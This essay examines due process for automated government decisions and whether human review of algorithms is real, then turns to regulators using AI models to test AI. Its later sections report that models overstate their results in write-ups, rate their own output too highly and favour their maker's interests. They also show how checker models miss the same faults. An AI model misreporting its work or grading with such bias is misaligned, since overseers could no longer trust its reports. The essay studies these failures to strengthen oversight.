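American courts usually decide how much procedure the Constitution requires with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost disability benefits after the government reviewed a questionnaire and medical reports, and argued that there should have been a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

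1. The private interest at stake, such as how much the person stands to lose and how soon the person could get it back.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it.
3. The government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The Court ruled against Eldridge because it thought that disability decisions rested on fairly reliable medical evidence, recipients could respond in writing, and a full hearing could follow later. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before the government cut off welfare, because people with no other income could not wait.

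Roughly, the test is that a safeguard is worth having if p × r × H > C, where p is the chance of a wrong decision, r is the share of errors the safeguard catches, H is the harm from each error and C is the cost per case. Suppose a wrong fraud finding by MiDAS did $5,000 of harm, and a $100 check by an official would have caught half of the errors. At the 93% error rate, each check would prevent an average of 0.93 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $2,325 of harm, so Michigan should clearly have paid for it. At a 1% error rate, it would prevent only $25 of harm, and the state could argue that an appeal afterwards was enough. No court applies the formula this literally, and the formula leaves out the injustice of branding an honest person a fraud.

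The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that this kind of balancing undervalues the safeguards that automated systems need. Having an expert examine the software might cost $50,000, which makes no sense in a dispute over $5,000. But if the expert finds an error that affects 20,000 people, the cost is $2.50 per person, and Citron wanted courts to consider everyone affected when they weigh the expense.

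Citron also observed that programmers can unintentionally change the law when they translate policy into code. In Colorado, they introduced more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system this way. Citron's remedies included an audit trail recording the facts and rules behind each decision, notices based on that trail, and training on automation bias for the officials who hear appeals. Citron also recommended that agencies publish their code, test it before use, and avoid automating decisions that call for discretion.

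In Michigan, these remedies would have exposed the problem much earlier than a lawsuit could. An audit trail would have shown that thousands of fraud findings rested on the rule "no reply within ten days means intentional fraud". Anyone could have seen that this rule was wrong by comparing it with the statute, without error statistics. Testing the software on a few hundred cases that staff had already decided would also have revealed the false accusations.

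The two approaches work best together. *Mathews* gives claimants an argument that judges already accept, but they usually use it after the harm has occurred. Citron's proposals could prevent the harm, but most require legislatures and agencies to adopt them. An agency using an LLM would have to publish prompts and test results, because the code would not reveal a rule like Michigan's.

### Automated fines after *Jarkesy*

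Due process limits how an agency may decide a case, and the right to a jury can bar the agency from deciding it at all. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the manager was entitled to a jury because the fine was meant to punish and the charge closely resembled common-law fraud.

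A federal agency covered by this ruling can still let software detect violations, calculate a proposed fine and draft the complaint. But if the defendant contests the fine, the agency has to prove its case in court. The defendant can also demand documents and question witnesses about how the software works. People who challenge a regulation seldom get to do this.

The ruling concerns the Seventh Amendment, which does not bind the states, so it would not have helped claimants in Michigan. The Court also listed public benefits among the matters that agencies may decide without a jury. It left standing a 1977 decision that allowed the federal workplace safety agency to impose fines in-house for breaches of new duties created by Congress. A fine for fitting the wrong truck brakes looks more like the fines in that case than a penalty for fraud, so the transport agency could argue that it needs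 no jury.

A haulier who receives an automated $500 penalty will usually pay it, even if it is wrong, because a lawyer would cost more. An agency could therefore send out thousands of doubtful fines and face a jury in only a handful of cases. For fines of this size, cheap appeals and clear evidence in the notice matter more than the jury right in *Jarkesy*.

### Why speed cameras mostly work

Speed cameras have issued automated fines for decades and work fairly well, although drivers dislike them. One common type photographs a car twice, half a second apart, against lines painted on the road at known distances. If the car has moved 10 metres, its speed is 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. Driving at that speed in a 50 km/h zone is an offence regardless of the driver's intent.

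A speed camera measures exactly what the law prohibits, whereas Robodebt and MiDAS inferred fortnightly or weekly income from a total for a longer period. The notice can include the photographs, time, place and limit, so the driver can redo the calculation. In many places a person checks the images before a fine is issued, and the authority tests the equipment regularly. The fine is usually modest, and the driver can contest it in court before paying.

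Cameras shift part of the burden of proof, because the notice goes to the car's owner, who may not have been driving. But an owner can normally remember who had the car last week, which is much easier than finding payslips from five years ago. A 2010 Cochrane review also found that crashes near cameras fell by 8% to 49% in the 28 studies that measured them, although many of the studies were weak.

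A well-designed system can still be run badly. In 2012 the Baltimore Sun reported that a city speed camera had fined the owner of a car stopped at a red light. An audit the city had not published found error rates above 10%, and Baltimore shut its cameras down the next year. The contractor received a share of each fine, so it had little reason to look for mistakes. But the car's owner could prove the error from the city's own pictures, which nobody could have done with a MiDAS questionnaire.

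The transport agency could automate some brake fines on the same model. A roadside machine that measures a truck's braking force against a published minimum would produce evidence that a haulier could check and dispute, perhaps by having the truck retested the same day. A score suggesting that the haulier's brakes are faulty would be a good reason to send an inspector but should never be the basis for a fine.

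## Testing whether human review is real

Lawmakers who want someone to be accountable for automated decisions usually require a human reviewer. But a reviewer who approves everything adds only a signature, and an agency can't tell whether its reviewers do this without measuring their performance.

### What the law asks of the reviewer

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. An agency that fully automates benefit cuts will normally need such a law. If it puts an official at the end of the process, it can argue that the decision is no longer "solely" automated.

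The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts, argued that it only supplied a number and that lenders made the decisions. The National Law Review reported that the court held that producing the score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A benefits office whose staff nearly always follow a fraud score could therefore need legal authorisation for the score, even if an official signs every decision. The court set no threshold for "strongly", so agencies can still dispute whether the ruling covers them.

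In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) described this as a move away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, appeared to have dropped this change from its first draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's revised text from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the right but would let an organisation automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would matter more to lenders than to agencies. The governments settled their position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament agree on a text.

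Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also covers systems that only assist an official. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives December 2, 2027, as the new start date for the uses on that list.

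*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises Article 14 for concentrating on suppliers, because automation bias also depends on how an organisation sets up the work. For example, a supplier can add an on-screen warning but has no control over caseworkers' quotas.

Since February 5, 2026, Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has let organisations make most significant decisions about people by machine alone. They must tell the person affected about the decision and let them make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the outcome. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox calls this a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

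The act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and a minister can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. They meet it if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, even if nobody uses that opportunity.

Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, is stricter. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant data and have authority to change the outcome. The reviewer must review every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions would still have no human involvement. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on May 29.

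The regulator has reason to be strict. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, many employers told the regulator that their recruitment software merely supported human decisions, but it found that often nobody was meaningfully involved. Public bodies could easily make the same mistake. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that review be "timely, meaningful, and competent".

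In the United States, the main federal rules are in memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office's director, Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. They cover high-impact AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. Adding a reviewer does not by itself remove a system from this category. Agencies must do the following:

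- Test the system before using it, and monitor it afterwards.
- Assess its impact, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it.
- Train the people who operate it.
- Provide human oversight "suitable" for the use.
- Give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document these practices, and must stop using any system that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks or unacceptably impede critical operations, and limited pilots are exempt. The memo also creates no rights that the public can enforce. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) calls such memos "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures. This memo's oversight requirement is still broad, because it does not define "suitable" or require an agency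 to find out how many errors its reviewers catch.

M-25-21 also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a federal agency could copy Robodebt's income averaging without triggering any of these requirements.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

The best-known critique of these policies is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Green also argues that an ineffective reviewer can do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and then taking the blame when it fails. Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then have a say.

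Laboratory studies had supported that pessimism. In a 1999 simulated flight task by Skitka and colleagues, people with a reliable but imperfect automated aid monitored their instruments worse than people without one. Dermatologists in a 2020 study became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which discusses both findings, also describes an experiment in which giving people a score did not make their decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them.

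More recent experiments help explain why people miss errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion if fixing it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people knew that the AI was usually but not always right. In one, participants became more confident in the AI's answers after researching the question online, even when the answers were wrong. Giving reviewers more time may therefore achieve little if they spend it looking for support for the AI's answer.

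These results don't prove that a trained official would do as badly. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to rush. Of the seven studies that tested experts on tasks from their own jobs, three found much weaker bias and four found none.

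Studies of public officials are more encouraging. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found that they followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made the participants wary of algorithms. It compared two sources of advice, so it does not measure how many errors civil servants would catch in their daily work.

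A software fault in Pennsylvania provided a more direct test. Staff on Allegheny County's child-maltreatment hotline decide which reports to investigate, with the help of a risk score. For a time, the system miscalculated some of the scores it displayed. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, which is probably why they did better than people who see only a score and a summary.

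### Ten thousand reviewed cases

Suppose a benefits agency's system decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. Officials review every decision before it takes effect. They reverse 100 of the errors (20%) and let the other 400 stand. Assume for now that they never reverse a correct decision.

The agency can truthfully report that a person reviewed every case, but the error rate has fallen only from 5% to 4%. At five minutes a case, the reviewers spent about 833 hours, or more than eight hours for each error they fixed. Some of the 400 people whose cases are still wrong may be worse off than with no review. For instance, if a British agency treats its review as meaningful, it may not offer them the safeguards that come with a solely automated decision.

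The agency would not know any of this from its own records, which show only 100 reversals in 10,000 cases. The override rate would also be 1% if the system had made 105 errors and the reviewers had caught 95% of them.

### Measures that expose a rubber stamp

No single measure can distinguish these two situations reliably, but several together can:

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
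|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Reviewers typically finish faster than anyone could read the file | A file can be open on the screen while nobody reads it |
| Override rate | Reviewers almost never disagree with the system | The system may be very accurate, or the overrides may be wrong |
| Planted errors | Reviewers approve most of the wrong decisions hidden in their queue | The planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
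| Written reasons | The same wording appears in file after file | A language model can vary the wording |
| Authority to refuse | Disagreeing takes extra approval or hurts the reviewer's performance figures | Reviewers may have authority and never use it |

Review time is the easiest thing to measure, because case-management software usually records it. It can show that a review was too short to be real, as with the 12 minutes that DOGE allowed for a whole regulatory proposal, but not that a longer review was careful.

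Planting errors is the most informative test. Airports have done this for years, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. The benefits agency could plant wrong decisions that claimants had overturned on appeal, disguising the details and removing each case before anyone sends a letter. If it hid 100 of these among the 10,000 claims and reviewers caught 20, it could be fairly confident that they catch between 13% and 29% of errors of that kind.

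The planted cases should be about as rare as real errors. In an experiment on searching images, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A training exercise with many planted errors will therefore make reviewers look better than they are in their daily work.

To estimate how often reviewers reverse correct decisions, which planted errors don't measure, an agency can have a second official decide a random sample of claims without seeing the system's output or the reviewer's decision. When the two officials disagree, a third can examine the file more closely. This is slow, so most agencies could do it for only a few hundred claims.

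Written reasons are more useful if the reviewer records a provisional decision before seeing the system's answer. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions, and *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) lists them among the ways designers try to reduce over-reliance. The agency can also analyse the provisional decisions. If reviewers record them in 300 cases, differ from the system in 40 and then adopt its answer in all 40, they are deferring to it.

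A reviewer's authority to refuse depends as much on working conditions as on the job description. Formal authority alone did not help the humanities endowment's acting chairman. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends telling overseers that they may override the system, training them on cases known to be wrong, and showing them the system's confidence and limits when they decide. Overriding the system also should not hurt the career of someone whose manager counts completed cases. An agency can check for subtler pressure, like that in HUD's reviewer guide, by comparing how many clicks, sentences and signatures a reviewer needs to agree with the system and to disagree with it.

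### When overrides make things worse

Reviewers also make mistakes by reversing correct decisions. Suppose the benefits agency's reviewers still catch 100 of the 500 errors but wrongly reverse 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions. They add 190 errors to the 400 they missed, for a total of 590, which is more than the agency would have had without them. Their override rate rises from 1% to 2.9%, which makes them look more conscientious, although about two-thirds of their overrides are wrong.

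Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and w the share of correct decisions that they wrongly reverse. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > w × (1 − e).

With e at 5% and c at 20%, w must be below about 1.05%. If the system improves until e is 1%, with c still at 20%, w must be below about 0.2%. Reviewers therefore have to leave correct decisions alone more reliably as the system improves.

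The briefing for workshop participants in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) included a blunt version of this argument, that organisations only use AI that is very good at its task, so people can barely detect its errors and do not make it more accurate. This claim was not a finding, and governments sometimes use very bad systems, such as MiDAS.

Evidence from American courts is mixed on whether judges make better decisions than algorithms. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of judges performed worse than an algorithm when they overrode its advice on bail, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. But in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised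 trial in Wisconsin and found that a risk score alone generally did worse than the judge, and that showing the judge the score did not improve the decisions.

An agency therefore cannot assume that a person and a machine together will outperform either one alone, and it should test all three arrangements on the same kind of case. It should also count different kinds of error separately, because the formula counts overpaying someone by A$50 and stopping an eligible person's rent money as one error each, although the second does far more harm. Where a statute gives an official discretion, a reviewer who shows leniency may be applying the law correctly even if the statistics count the override as a mistake.

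This argues for concentrating reviewers where a mistake does the most harm and where they can learn something the system doesn't know. Suppose 3,000 of the agency's 10,000 decisions are refusals, and these include 400 of the 500 errors. If officials review only the refusals, the same 833 hours allow almost 17 minutes for each one. Assume that the extra time lets them catch half of the wrong refusals, while they still wrongly reverse 2% of the 2,600 correct ones:

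| | Wrong refusals | Other errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Officials review refusals only | 200 | 152 | 352 |

The assumption that officials would catch half of the errors is optimistic, and the agency should test it with planted errors before relying on it. Approvals issued without human review would be solely automated, so a European agency would need a law that allows them, and a British one would have to offer the statutory safeguards. Officials should still check a random sample of approvals, because the agency can approve a claim for too little money.

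Other tasks need people before or after the system acts. M-25-21 gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm and so cannot wait for human approval. Officials can decide beforehand when it should trigger and investigate afterwards whether it triggered correctly. For arithmetic such as calculating a licence fee, a person will do more good by testing the formula once than by approving 10,000 results.

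*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* argues that research on oversight pays too much attention to the official, and asks whether the person affected has the opportunity to understand, question and reshape the decision. That opportunity can also help catch errors, because the claimant often has the missing fact, such as which months someone affected by Robodebt had worked.

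## Using AI to regulate AI

An agency that regulates AI companies can use AI in the same ways as one that regulates hauliers. But it has an extra problem, because its tools come from the firms it oversees or closely resemble the products it is testing.

Suppose a government office must approve every powerful AI model before the developer can release it. The office could automate its work one step at a time:

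1. A model reads the research and drafts a safety standard, for instance that a new system may give dangerous chemical instructions in no more than one test in 10,000.
2. A second model writes the test questions and puts them to the new system.
3. A third model reads the answers and grades each one as a pass or a fail.
4. A fourth compares the developer's compliance report with the standard. (The developer probably used a model to write the report.)
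5. A fifth condenses everything into two pages for the official who signs the approval.

The official in this example reads two pages that depend on four earlier outputs, which may all have gone unexamined. People would call it assistance if the office automated only one of these steps, but by automating several, the office could end up delegating the whole decision without choosing to.

### What AI already does

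Grading is probably the most automated step. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call the use of one language model to check another "a default instrument of AI oversight". Models used this way, known as LLM judges, score benchmarks, filter training text and monitor systems after release, and they are much cheaper and faster than human graders. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes free testing software called Inspect, which lets one model grade another's answers.

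AI use is probably also spreading to research and drafting. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) thought it likely that everyone working in AI governance already relied on chatbots, at least for research help and editing.

Planning and judgment are harder to hand over to AI. Epoch AI, an independent research group that tests AI models, has tried to automate its own work. In February 2026 one of its senior researchers gave AI several of his tasks, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the best models earned 65% of the available marks on a wider set of tasks. A month later Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%, but none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

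The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the key findings. Those weaknesses would matter a lot to the licensing office, which needs new ideas to design its tests and must pick out the key findings for the official. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so an evaluator could already delegate some well-defined analysis to AI.

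### Caputo's conditions for delegating

Caputo's 2025 paper compares a capable AI system to an administrative agency. Congress relies on an agency's expertise, but that expertise also makes it hard for Congress to tell when the agency has drifted from its purpose. Administrative law developed partly to deal with this. Caputo takes four conditions from it for people who want AI to help govern AI:

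- A clear and limited purpose. The model should get guidance like the "intelligible principle" that Congress owes an agency.
- Reserved decisions. People should design the most important mechanisms, such as critical risk thresholds, or at least closely instruct and supervise the AI that does.
- Stated reasons. The model should explain its decisions and follow a set procedure, so that people can check the process even if they cannot judge the answer.
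- Public participation. The model should have to consider human comments and answer them, since the people affected often know things that experts don't.

Caputo would allow substantial delegation within these limits. A company might ask a model how capable a system must be before it needs a full risk evaluation, and an accountable person would then accept or reject the proposal. A model could also decide where to concentrate red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The model would have to explain its choices, and a person would have to approve any very large shift.

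The second condition is the most important, but it is hard to say which thresholds are critical. Suppose the office runs a full evaluation only if a new system scores above 60% on a biology exam. If a dangerous system scores 55%, the office never fully evaluates it and never decides whether the danger is acceptable. An official should therefore choose the exam cutoff as deliberately as the limit on acceptable danger, even though the cutoff looks like a technical setting.

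The third condition is weaker for AI than for agencies, because a model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer. Caputo hopes methods for reading a model's internal workings will eventually give people more assurance than they get from human officials. They may, but the office could not rely on them yet.

Caputo calls the analysis preliminary. The comparison with agencies does not account for the tendency of copies of a single model to make the same mistakes, whereas an agency's employees have different blind spots and argue with each other.

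### Speed, skill and legitimacy

The most obvious argument for using AI is speed. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) supports requiring government approval for dangerous models but warns that administrative procedure may be too slow to keep up with AI progress. A rule that takes a year to write may describe systems that developers have already replaced. AI can shorten the drafting, but not the comment period or the usual 30 days before a rule takes effect. It would probably save more time in testing, which normally has no such waiting periods.

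Expertise is also scarce. Caputo points out in the later article on administrative law that the federal government is cutting its expert staff just as it adopts AI. If each new system produces 50,000 test transcripts, an examiner who spends three minutes on each would need 2,500 hours, more than a working year, to read them all, while a model could do it in a day.

Checking a model's findings can also take much less work than producing them but, as with drafting, this doesn't extend to checking for what the model missed. An examiner can confirm that a question draws out dangerous instructions by asking it again, but an approval depends on confirming that no such question exists, which the examiner cannot easily do.

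Caputo adds that courts, Congress and the public could also use AI to search large records and test an agency's assumptions at much lower cost. This is a good reply to the worry that only the agency would gain from AI, but it holds only if the agency publishes the records.

One argument against having a model do the grading is that officials would lose the skill to judge. Examiners learn to recognise a bad answer by grading thousands of them. If a model does all the grading, in ten years the office may have nobody who can tell whether the model grades well. The office can avoid this with fairly little work by having examiners grade a random 2% of the transcripts without seeing the model's grades. This would take 50 hours per system and also measure the model's error rate.

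Legitimacy is a harder problem. People who think an official accepted too much risk can complain to their representatives or sue, but they can't hold a model to account in either way. An official who says only that the model recommended the limit has not explained why the risk is acceptable. This objection seems strong for the safety limit but weak for grading, where most people would just want accurate grades.

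AI could also write the standard that other AI systems apply. Suppose a standard drafted by AI omits the possibility that a system might behave worse in long conversations than in short ones. The test questions follow the standard, so they are all short. The grader finds no failures, the compliance model confirms that the developer ran every required test, and the summary lists the system as having passed. Each step is correct given the one before, and none of the results reveal the omission. Human drafters make such omissions too, but different people then run the tests, and one of them may notice. An office that automates several of these steps needs information from outside the automated process, such as incident reports, public comments and tests by independent researchers.

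### When both checkers miss the same fault

One safeguard is to have a second model check the first. If each model misses 10% of the faults in the systems it examines, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss a given fault 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

They probably aren't independent. Gorbett and colleagues give the general formula:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

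Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if both models miss exactly the same faults. With a correlation of 0.5, the share of faults that both models miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, or 55 of every 1,000. A second model still helps, since one model alone would miss 100, but an office that assumed the misses were unrelated would expect only 10 and so underestimate the remaining faults more than fivefold.

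The same formula can compare different partners for the first model:

| Second checker | Misses alone | Correlation with the first | Missed by both, per 1,000 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100 |
| A similar model | 10% | 0.5 | 55 |
| A more accurate model | 5% | 0.5 | 38 |
| A person working separately | 20% | 0 | 20 |

The person misses twice as many faults as the similar model but is still a better partner if the correlation is below about 0.29. A correlation of zero is optimistic, because some faults are hard for everyone to catch. The person should also finish grading before looking at the model's grades, to avoid automation bias.

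An error correlation of 0.5 is realistic for today's best models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each matched the reference answer 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the paper's measure, the three models provided about as much independent information as 1.4 judges.

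The three judges did worse on a second set of comparisons, from a safety dataset. They averaged 71% accuracy, the correlation was 0.60, and a majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the reference answers, but a licensing office would face many debatable cases too.

Buying AI models from different companies may not do much to prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. But Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors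 of a different kind of AI judge, perhaps because both read instructions too literally or because the human raters disagreed.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on claims known to be true or false. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between the two from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted barely fell, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another method of reading the models' internal activity. In the licensing example, the same drop in correlation would catch 9 more faults per 1,000, while halving the second model's miss rate would catch 17 more. The office should generally give the second checker's accuracy priority over its difference from the first.

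Whether a larger, mixed panel of models is more accurate than a small panel of the best ones depends on the cases. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight models to six frontier ones. On the first set of comparisons, the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three best models (91.5% against 93.3%), but on the safety set the mixed panel did best of all, at 71.3%. An office would have to try several panels on cases like its own.

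Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues suggest giving both models a claim and its opposite, for instance that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, both have made a mistake. The licensing office could ask whether a report meets a requirement and, in a separate question, whether it fails to. This method misses cases where both models consistently give the wrong answer. The check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes.

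Planting known faults is more reliable, as it is with human reviewers. If the office plants 200 faults and both models miss the same 11, the shared miss rate is probably between 3% and 10%. Even this small sample is enough to rule out the 1% expected if the models' errors were independent.

### Models that favour their own work

Models also tend to rate their own output too highly. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse. Epoch AI found the same tendency in November 2026, when the models Hong studied preferred their own output to better human work. This is particularly worrying for an office that grades with AI, because a biased grader will mark down the human answers that could reveal its mistakes.

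A model's account of its own results may be unreliable too. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch test in which AI models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, but the models' write-ups overstated what they had done. If a developer uses such a model to write its compliance report and the office uses the same model to check it, the office may accept exaggerated claims. Examiners should recalculate the important figures from the raw test results.

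The office should also avoid using a model to grade its own work or that of a closely related model. Removing names may not be enough, because a grader can favour text that resembles its own. The office can measure this bias by giving the grader, say, 100 pairs of answers, each with one by a human and one by a machine, in which experts agree that the human's answer is better. If the grader chooses the machine's answer in 40 of them, the office should not use it to compare human and machine work.

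### Renting tools from the firms an agency regulates

The US Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Google's Gemini creates a conflict of interest even if nobody behaves badly. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. One of the department's agencies, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, sets vehicle safety standards and can order recalls. If that agency uses Gemini to draft a rule on driverless cars, it will be using a tool supplied by a company with a large stake in the rule.

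A regulator's AI model could favour the company that made it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested how models discuss controversies about AI companies, and found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treat their own company's controversies more favourably. The study could not determine whether the companies intended this. It shows that an agency has to check for this bias, but it is not evidence that Gemini would favour Waymo, because Google is not among the four companies.

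The agency could ask the model to assess the same crash report 200 times, naming Waymo in half of the runs and a rival in the other half. If the model recommends a recall in 30 of the Waymo runs and 50 of the others, the agency should not use it to assess crash reports. Bias is harder to detect in a general rule that names no company. Suppose Gemini proposes a safety test that Waymo's sensors pass easily and a rival's cameras fail. The test might be the right one, so the agency needs engineers who can defend the test without referring to the model.

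The supplier might also learn too much from an agency's prompts. They can reveal which defects the agency suspects and what penalties it is considering, and they might include a rival's confidential data. The agency's contract should forbid the supplier to use the prompts for any other purpose or share them with related companies. The agency could avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers, although the model's developer may also be a firm it regulates.

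The conflict is worse for an AI regulator because its suppliers are the firms it oversees. A regulator that does all its testing with one company's model may hesitate to suspend that company's licence, since it could lose access to the model. It should keep a second supplier ready and practise switching.

The government can also put pressure on its AI suppliers. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) says that the administration has retaliated against AI companies for refusing certain uses of their technology. A company that needs both government contracts and the government's approval for its next model may give in to demands that have nothing to do with safety.

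### The lawsuit over the federal review of frontier models

In early August 2026, the US government introduced a framework for reviewing some frontier models, the most capable ones, before release. It calls the framework voluntary and has described it only in general terms. Allen's organisation, the nonprofit Protect Democracy, used the Freedom of Information Act to request the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the review. On September 1 the nonprofit sued the Office of the National Cyber Director and three other federal bodies over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

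The government soon produced 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought revealed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found in response, as Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes:

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
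|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, privileged internal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about "trusted partners" with early access to a model | 46 | National security, the same statute, confidential business information |

The Trump administration refused to release information on an AI testing framework despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for refusing.

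The legal authority for the review depends on whether it is voluntary in practice. Mark and Scher argue that a compulsory approval scheme would need a new statute, partly because of the major questions doctrine. A voluntary one needs much less authority, and the government can usually issue guidance without notice and comment. But if companies cannot realistically refuse, the framework works like a binding rule and is open to the same challenge as EPA's guidance on chemical risks. Allen argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is true, because the government's letter does not reveal what the framework requires or who takes part.

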